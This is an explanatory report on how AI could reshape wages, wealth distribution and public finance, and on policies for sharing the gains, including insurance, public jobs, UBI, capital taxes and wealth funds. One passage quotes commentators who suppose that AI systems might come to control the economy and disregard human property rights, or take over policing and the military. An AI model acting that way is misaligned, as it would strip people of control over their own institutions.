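Many displaced workers earn less in their next job, whether or not AI contributed to their layoff. Among Americans who lost a long-held full-time job between 2023 and 2025 and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before. The share was 62% in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 73% of displaced long-term workers aged 25 to 54 had found work, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64.

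In Goldman's data on earlier technologies, which go back to 1979, young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much in earnings as other workers did in the ten years after losing a job to technology. Many people in AI-exposed jobs belong to those groups, so they may recover fairly well. But in the past, a graduate who lost one kind of office job could usually look for another, and AI may now be reducing demand for both kinds of job.

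The comparison covers only people who had jobs, so it leaves out the young people whom employers in exposed occupations have stopped hiring.

### How much do customers gain?

Customers may gain more from AI than the companies that sell it. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, which created far more wealth for people buying and selling goods than for railway owners.

Competition largely determines how the gains are divided. Suppose an accountant prepares 400 tax returns a year for $300 each and could earn $50,000 in another job. AI can prepare each return at a cost of $10, so all 400 clients switch to it.

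| | Competition brings the price to $50 | One seller charges $290 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients save | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| AI sellers' profit | $16,000 | $112,000 |
| Accountant loses | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Total gain | $46,000 | $46,000 |

The economy gains the same amount in both cases, and the accountant loses the same amount. Whether most of the benefit goes to 400 clients or to one company's shareholders depends on competition. Each client in the first case saves only $250, which helps explain why people notice AI's job losses more easily than its benefits.

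Barr makes the same distinction in the speech covered by Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", but if a few of them dominate, more income will go to their owners. According to IANS's *US* (2026), Barr thinks competition has kept access fairly broad so far. The rapid fall in AI prices supports this.

Cheaper services help some people more than others. Someone who couldn't afford a lawyer may now get useful legal advice for almost nothing, while a family that spends most of its income on rent and food will save little until AI makes those cheaper too.

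### Ricardo's change of mind

Since the Industrial Revolution, economists have disagreed about whether machines hurt workers. In 1819, David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the British Parliament that such fears were unfounded. Two years later, he wrote that replacing labour with machinery was often "very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, describes this as the discovery of capital-biased technological change, which reduces demand for labour and increases demand for capital. If the bias is strong enough, wages can fall while total output rises. Krugman says economists still debate whether Ricardo was right about Britain, partly because the data are poor. The weavers whose wages collapsed after the power loom arrived certainly lost, but their case doesn't show whether workers as a whole did.

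Ricardo's change of mind is a good reason not to assume that higher output must raise wages. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because British workers eventually became much richer.

### Could wealth keep concentrating?

Trammell and Patel begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without heavy taxes or disasters such as wars, rich people come to own more and more because they save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

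Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past because workers were scarce, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. As the rich bought more machines, the return on each machine fell and each worker became more valuable. If the number of machines doubles and the return on each falls by 60%, their owners' total income from them drops by a fifth. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports this account for the United States, finding that businesses there can't easily replace labour with capital.

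With full automation, robots would stay useful as they multiplied, so their owners' share of income would approach 100%, as in Restrepo's model.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US, it is currently 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth earned the same return, income inequality would rise to 0.75, above the highest figure on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

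Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient to rise above 0.75 because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house does not help make robots or chips. The Gini coefficient for shares is at least 0.9.

Differences in saving and returns could then widen the gap indefinitely. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 12% a year and reinvests 80% of that income. Another has $1 million, earns 8% and reinvests half. After 50 years, the first family has about $980 million and the second has about $7 million. Both are much richer, but the first family has gone from 10 times as wealthy as the second to about 140 times.

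In the past, heirs often spent their fortunes, and new entrepreneurs overtook old families. If AI does the entrepreneurs' work, overspending becomes the main way for a rich family to fall behind, and trusts that limit what heirs can spend could prevent even that. AI might help small savers by pooling their money and finding them better investments. Trammell and Patel think this could narrow the gap in returns, but they doubt it would close it.

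### Would labour's share fall to zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it will reach 100%. Investors stop adding machines when the return on one more no longer covers its loss of value and the return they want for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and that savers want about 3% a year for waiting. For investors to keep adding machines, the return on one more could never fall below 33% a year, however many there already were.

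In a standard growth model where the elasticity of substitution *σ* is constant and above 1, this leads to a simple result:

capital's long-run share = (*B*/*h*)^(*σ* − 1)

Here *h* is the return that investors need. *B* is the return that machines would still earn if there were an almost unlimited number of them per worker. If *B* is at least as large as *h*, machines keep accumulating and capital's share approaches 100%. With *σ* equal to 2:

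| *B* | Capital's share if investors need 33% | If they need 13% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 10% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 61% | Approaches 100% |
| 40% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |

Rapid progress therefore works against itself to some extent, because it makes machines better at replacing people but also makes them obsolete sooner.

Albrecht calls the zero-labour economy a knife-edge case, but that seems too strong, because any *B* above *h* produces it. The 1.2-year doubling time in *The AI industrial explosion* implies a return of almost 80% a year after replacing worn-out equipment. That return would pass Albrecht's test even if obsolescence reduced it by another 30 percentage points. A shortage of land or energy could lower the return later.

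The objection is stronger for the years before full automation. While people still do some essential tasks, capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and stay there, leaving workers with a substantial income.

People might also keep finding new work to do for each other, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects. Trammell and Patel reply that their conclusion holds even if some jobs remain human, as long as customers accept a machine-made alternative when it becomes cheap enough. But even a small amount of protected human work would greatly increase poorer households' share of income. Suppose customers always spent 10% of all income on human work, everyone earned an equal part of that, and the other 90% went to people in proportion to the shares they own. The bottom half of households would then receive 5.9% of all income instead of 1%.

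### Would people still own the machines?

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but thinks the assumptions are unlikely to hold. One assumption is that people continue to own the capital. If AI systems can own property and are better investors than people, they will eventually own nearly everything. If they can't own property but control the economy in practice, they may have little reason to respect human ownership.

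Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likewise finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey humans and the property laws of 2025. Thompson also expects people's ideas about property to change considerably if AI makes goods abundant. A family that plans to live off its shares for centuries relies on courts and governments to enforce its claims throughout.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. Workers have had political power partly because the economy needed them, but people could also keep some power through their ability to cause damage. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disagrees, because if machines also take over policing and the military, people's threats may stop working at about the same time as their labour loses its value. Mowshowitz finds this objection convincing.

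Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality is bad in itself. Someone who is a thousand times richer than they are today and never gets ill might not mind that others own galaxies. Mowshowitz thinks the better reason to worry is that wealth can buy political power, so extreme inequality could make it harder for everyone else to keep even a small share.

These objections matter most for the distant future. As long as companies and their shareholders control AI, as they do now, the ownership figures are a reasonable guide to who receives its profits.

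### Countries with few chips

Ownership of AI is also concentrated in a few countries. The five laboratories that use roughly 40% of the world's AI compute are all American, and the nine cloud companies in TrendForce's spending forecast are all American or Chinese. Some of their data centres are in other countries. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states for the oil there rather than the workers. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so the host country gains mainly from selling electricity and land, from taxes, and from any share it owns in the project.

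Countries that sell office work to foreign companies, such as India and the Philippines, could lose income before most of their own employers adopt AI. Suppose a country exports $40 billion of customer support and programming a year, and its clients replace half of it with AI at a fifth of the price. The country loses $20 billion of exports, while its clients save $16 billion and AI sellers receive $4 billion. The country's people also get cheaper AI services, which could be especially valuable where doctors and lawyers are scarce. However, the workers who lose their jobs may get little of that benefit.

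Countries where most people farm, build or do other physical work are safer for now, but full automation would remove their main way of catching up with richer ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They could import existing machines and methods, which helped workers who had been producing very little to produce much more. If robots can do the work, companies have no need to build new factories where labour is cheap. Countries' incomes would instead depend on how much capital their people own. A country with a twentieth as much capital per person as the United States would have roughly a twentieth of the income per person, and it could stay that far behind even if both economies grew quickly.

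Natural resources would help some countries, but their owners receive only about 5% of world income. The poorest countries would get no more than that share from resources even if they owned all of them. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel expect resources to become more valuable only in the very long run, when robot factories and solar panels start to fill the available land.

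A leading country could also widen its lead quickly. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year and everyone else grew by 5%, after just over five years it would be producing more than the rest of the world combined.

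## How could the gains be shared?

Governments could help people who lose their jobs, create new jobs, tax the owners of AI, or give everyone a stake in it. The best mix depends on how far automation goes. Insurance and retraining suit an economy with plenty of other work, but if little human work remained, governments would have to share out the income from capital.

| Policy | What people get | Who would probably pay | When it would help most |
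| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment and wage insurance | Part of their lost pay, for a limited time | Workers, employers or taxpayers in general | As soon as layoffs rise |
| Retraining | Skills for another job | Taxpayers, charities or employers | While there are other jobs to train for |
| Public jobs | A wage | Taxpayers, including AI companies | When private employers offer too few jobs |
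| Universal basic income (UBI) | A regular cash payment | Consumers or owners of capital | When most people can't live on wages |
| Public wealth fund, or shares for everyone | Dividends or shares | Companies that hand over shares, or taxpayers who buy them | After the shares have had years to grow |

### Help for people who lose their jobs

American unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) points out that this program already exists and that workers can claim benefits without proving AI caused their layoff. But six months may be too short for someone who has to change occupation, and longer benefits make people search less urgently for work.

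Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $42,000 would get $4,000 a year. In the studies that Dynan and colleagues review, eligible workers were more likely to find jobs, and their long-run earnings were about the same as other workers'. The programme's authorisation has lapsed, and it doesn't cover jobs lost after June 2022. A government that set up a version for AI would have to decide which layoffs AI caused, or cover everyone at a higher cost.

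The evidence on retraining is mixed. Some programmes have produced large and lasting gains in earnings, so Solon and Gramm are too sweeping when they argue that past programmes did little for the people they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else. The successful programmes screen applicants, teach skills for industries that are hiring locally, and give participants practical support. Short courses also seem safer than long ones if AI may soon change the jobs people retrain for.

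RAISE US has more than $500 million for pilot programmes, starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). That is about $33 for each of the 15 million US workers Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace over a decade. The pilots could show which kinds of training work, but governments or employers would have to pay for training on that scale.

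Shorter hours can spread a loss of work across more people. If a firm with ten employees has a fifth less work, it can move all ten to a four-day week instead of laying off two. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme, the state replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits the scheme with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme worked because most of the lost work came back. If AI took the work permanently, the state would have to keep paying indefinitely or let the workers lose their jobs.

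Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that labour unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This would put unemployed people in touch with unions, whose membership is at a historic low, and might give workers more say in how employers use AI.

These policies mostly help people who have already had a job. So far, the clearest sign of AI in US employment data is that firms are hiring fewer people in their early twenties, and a graduate who has never had a job has no previous wage to insure. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) focuses on this group and discusses national service as a way into work.

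### Creating jobs instead of replacing income

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants full employment to be the main goal. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, makes four objections to UBI and to plans that give everyone equal dividends or shares:

- They undervalue the purpose and social contact that people get from work.
- They ignore how a shortage of workers raises wages and gives employees more power.
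- They would use up money that could create jobs.
- They miss a chance to meet needs such as care for children and older people.

Sperling would pay for the jobs with revenue from AI-driven productivity gains. The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar's website carried in May, also calls for using money from AI to fund a mass employment programme.

The main precedent for a public jobs programme is the New Deal of the 1930s. Two of its programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, each employed about 3 million people in a labour force of about 50 million. A programme employing the same share of the labour force today would employ about 10 million people. At an assumed $50,000 per job, it would cost $500 billion a year.

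Sperling cites research finding that people who took part in the Conservation Corps lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But participants were mostly young men doing outdoor work during the Depression, and a 50-year-old former accountant might gain less from a job in a care home. Dynan and colleagues think care would suit a modern programme better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment. Many older people will want care they can't afford, so public carers need not take work from private ones.

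Some evidence suggests that people value work for more than the pay. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to work for free for a while. In a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future with very few human jobs, 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% UBI.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, cites research that limits this argument. If people understand how work benefits them, they can choose to work, and the government need not make payments depend on it. Requiring work helps only if it benefits others, for example through social stability, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them.

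US unemployment was 4.1% when Sperling wrote, compared with almost 25% in 1933, so a programme that hired 10 million people now would take many of them from private employers.

### Why taxes on wages would raise less

If the government taxes wages at 30% and workers receive 53% of national income, the tax raises about 16% of national income. If their share fell to 5%, the same tax would raise 1.5%. Raising the rate helps only up to a point, because people then work less or hide more of their pay. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a tax on labour can raise:

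maximum revenue / GDP = labour share / (1 + *ε* × labour share)

Here *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If it is 0.5:

| Labour share | Revenue from a 30% tax (share of GDP) | Maximum revenue (share of GDP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53% | 16% | 42% |
| 20% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 5% |

Tax revenue in dollars would not necessarily fall. If the economy grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 53% to 5%, a 30% tax on wages would raise nearly as much money as before. The government could still employ about as many teachers, but it would have almost nothing extra for people who had lost their income.

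Smaller changes also affect public budgets, because most rich countries tax wages more heavily than capital. If a country taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, and the labour share falls by five percentage points, it loses revenue worth 1% of national income.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate this effect for the European Union. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, yet budget deficits widen by nearly 1% of output. This assumes that governments expand health care, education and other services by about 11%, which is as much as people want. Services could grow by only 7.3% without widening the deficit. If governments didn't expand them at all, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of output. Foreign ownership makes the problem worse, since profits that go abroad may escape both capital and consumption taxes.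 That matters for countries that buy most of their AI from American companies.

Dynan and colleagues find a similar effect in the United States:

| What AI does over 30 years | Reduction in federal debt (share of GDP) |
| --- | --- |
| Adds 0.5 points a year to productivity growth, with the gains going to the wages and capital of the richest fifth | 49% |
| Adds 1 point a year, with all the gains going to that group's capital | 49% |
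| Adds 1 point a year, with the gains going to the group's wages and capital | 94% |

Doubling the growth rate does not improve the debt figure in the second row any further, because they assume a tax rate of about 15% on the new capital income, compared with 25.9% on the group's income in general. All three figures may be too optimistic, because most of the improvement comes from assuming that government spending grows more slowly than the economy, and US politicians have let much of it keep pace in the past.

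### What could governments tax instead?

Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxes on consumption, such as a sales tax, which don't reduce the return on investing. Suppose the tax adds 25% to prices, so that $100 buys $80 worth of goods. Someone who instead invests the $100 at 20% has $120 a year later, which buys $96 worth, or 20% more. A 20% tax on investment income would cut that return to 16%. People with existing fortunes also pay the consumption tax when they spend them.

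*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that consumption taxes generally fall hardest on poorer people, who spend more of their income. Equal cash payments can reverse this. If the tax takes 20% of total spending and the average household spends $50,000 including the tax, it raises enough to pay every household $10,000. A household that spends $40,000 pays $8,000 in tax and ends up $2,000 ahead, while one that spends $1 million pays $200,000. But a consumption tax would raise little if AI systems used most of the economy's output themselves, for example to build more AI. Governments would then have to tax AI's capital directly.

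Taxing unusually high profits can also raise money without discouraging investment. If a company needs a return of at least 10% to build a data centre and it earns 18%, the government could tax the extra 8 points heavily and the company would still build. In practice, the 18% may make up for other projects that failed, so the government can't easily tell how much of it is extra.

A token tax is a tax on the text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood favour it only for private use, where it works like a sales tax. If businesses paid it too, a bank would pay the tax on its own AI use and again through the prices of suppliers that use AI. A fixed charge per token would also take up a larger share of the price as tokens got cheaper. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is 10% of the price when they cost $1, but it would be more than the price after a year in which prices fell 13-fold.

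Taxes on compute or robots would discourage companies from buying equipment, so Korinek and Lockwood would save them for an economy that AI dominates. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that critics also find robot and automation taxes hard to define and administer. To tax software that replaces workers, for example, lawmakers would have to decide whether to include spreadsheets.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should subsidise AI and tax other capital. In its model, AI raises manual workers' pay relative to mental workers' pay. A well-paid analyst can currently work far fewer hours than a warehouse worker, earn the same amount and so pay low taxes. If AI narrows the pay gap, the analyst has to work longer to earn that amount, which makes cutting hours less tempting. The case for a subsidy would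 weaken if AI widened the gap, as cheaper AI does between graduates and other workers in the Cleveland Fed model.

### Should workers who gain compensate those who lose?

Jackson and Kanik (2026) model three kinds of worker in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. AI replaces the first kind, such as routine coders, and their pay falls. The second kind, such as machine learning engineers, build AI, and their pay rises faster than GDP. The third kind, such as nurses, do neither, and their pay rises in line with GDP.

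In a simplified version of the model with one coder and one engineer, the tax on the engineer depends on how much the coder should get:

| | Coder's pay | Engineer's pay | Tax that keeps the coder at 100 | Tax that gives both the same income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| AI improves | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| AI improves further | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

The tax rate needed just to protect the coder's old income rises at first and then falls, because the engineer's pay eventually grows much faster than the coder's loss. Sharing the gains equally requires a rate that keeps rising.

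A monopoly on AI at first makes too little profit to compensate the workers it displaces, so the government has to tax the engineers as well as the monopoly. Later, a tax on the monopoly's profits is enough. Jackson and Kanik find that the engineers would always be better off after tax if the government restored competition.

The model is more useful for the next few years than for full automation. It assumes that workers make AI without chips or data centres, so in a competitive market all income goes to workers and there are no capital owners to tax. It also assumes that high taxes don't make engineers work less or move abroad.

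### Does taxing capital slow growth?

Taxing capital usually reduces investment, but how much this matters depends on whether the economy still needs workers. Suppose a tax cuts investment by a fifth and people spend the revenue.

In the first economy, machines do a third of the work and people do the rest. It invests 20% of its output before the tax is introduced and 16% afterwards, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Output falls and then settles at a lower level.

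In the second economy, machines do all the work and earn a 20% return each year after replacing worn-out equipment. Without the tax, owners reinvest half of this return and the economy grows by 10% a year. With the tax, they reinvest 40% and growth falls to 8%. After 20 years, output is 4.7 times its original level instead of 6.7 times.

| Output compared with no tax | After 20 years | After 40 years | In the long run |
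| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do two thirds of the work | −5% | −8% | −11% |
| Machines do all the work | −31% | −52% | The gap keeps growing |

The second row shows why a government might wait to tax capital. If it left capital untaxed for 20 years, it could then collect 44% more each year than if it had taxed it from the start. But in the meantime, people who had lost their wages would get nothing from the tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare this choice to deciding how much of a growing crop to harvest. In a simple model of an economy that AI dominates, they find that the best tax takes about 4% of AI's capital each year, which matches a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. The tax in the example also takes 4% of the capital, a fifth of its 20% return.

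The effect on growth also depends on what the government does with the money. If it bought new shares instead of handing out cash, and companies used the proceeds to buy machines, growth would slow much less, but people would wait longer for the income.

### Could the capital move abroad?

Companies can't easily move a finished data centre, but they can build the next one in another country. Suppose a country taxes $100 billion of capital income at 15% and collects $15 billion. If it raises the rate to 25% and 40% of the capital leaves, it still collects $15 billion but has fewer data centres.

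If countries coordinated to set the same tax rate, companies could not lower their taxes by moving. Slashdot summarises an argument that a global progressive tax on capital is the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. Each country would have an incentive to stay out and attract data centres with a lower rate, as Gulf states with cheap energy might. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021, so some coordination is possible, but agreeing on a rate high enough to replace taxes on wages would be much harder.

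Governments can also tax things that don't move. Consumers pay sales taxes where they live, and a country where land or electricity is scarce can charge data centres more for it. Owning shares is another solution, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company puts its chips.

### Cash, services or shares?

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), the proposals for sharing income after full automation differ mainly in how much control they give people over capital:

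| Scheme | What control citizens have |
| --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | None, because wealthy owners decide what to give |
| UBI | They can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Public wealth fund | The state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | They own shares themselves |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | They can also shut down machines that they own |

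The last scheme is partly a thought experiment. Workers can strike today, and owners of a kill switch could do something similar once robots did the work. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that putting such switches on critical infrastructure would be very dangerous if done badly.

Those who prefer shares to cash worry that governments will stop paying UBI once they no longer need workers. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many retired and disabled people. People could also use their UBI to buy shares. It might still be better for the state to provide shares directly if people would save too little, if concentrated ownership would threaten everyone else's political power, or if only large funds could invest in private companies. Trammell and Ho don't choose between the two options, and conclude that the debate resembles the familiar one over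 whether to give poor people cash or food stamps.

All of these schemes are expensive compared with current AI revenue. A UBI of $15,000 a year would cost the United States more than $5 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, at the third-quarter rate, would cover about 2% of that. Evidence on how people would respond to a UBI is limited. Cash payments such as the dividends from Alaska's oil fund have had modest to moderate effects on how much people work, but most of the payments researchers have studied were small or made long ago.

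A wealth fund would also take time to pay people much. If the US government owned 10% of OpenAI at its $1.25 trillion valuation and paid out 4% of the stake's value annually, each American would receive about $15 a year. To raise that to $1,500, OpenAI would have to become 100 times as valuable, or the fund would need stakes in many more companies.

Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in having a public fund own company shares rather than raising taxes. Congress can cut a tax with a narrow majority, while selling off the fund might be harder. Companies also try to reduce their taxes but want to increase returns to their shareholders, who would include the fund. But politicians might use the fund to favour particular companies, and it could lose heavily in a crash if it bought shares with borrowed money.

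Several US politicians made proposals of this kind in 2026. News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies, and discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Huamani's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). President Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to talk about "giving back" to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a UBI if job losses proved permanent. Under a 2025 plan from Senator Kelly's office, leading AI companies would contribute to a fund that invests in the country's strengths.

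A tax on AI companies' profits would have raised nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic in the third quarter, because both made losses. A 5% tax on their revenue would raise about $5 billion a year, or $20 per American adult. Taxes on capital gains could raise more at this stage, since investors' gains have come well before the companies' profits.

### Should governments act before the effects are clear?

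Waiting would let governments see who needs help. But when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s, much of the policy debate came only after the damage was done. If AI's gains go mainly to wealthy owners, those owners may also become powerful enough to block later reforms.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments could start with modest public purchases of shares and a limited version of the old programme for workers displaced by trade, then expand both if AI's effects grew. Help for displaced workers would be useful even without AI, while the shares would add some financial risk.

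Congress could also pass laws that take effect automatically, for instance if unemployment stayed above a set level or capital's share of income rose above a set percentage. An unemployment trigger could miss graduates who settle for worse jobs, and a capital-share trigger could go off just because companies own more chips that quickly lose value. Subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment before calculating capital's share would avoid the second problem.
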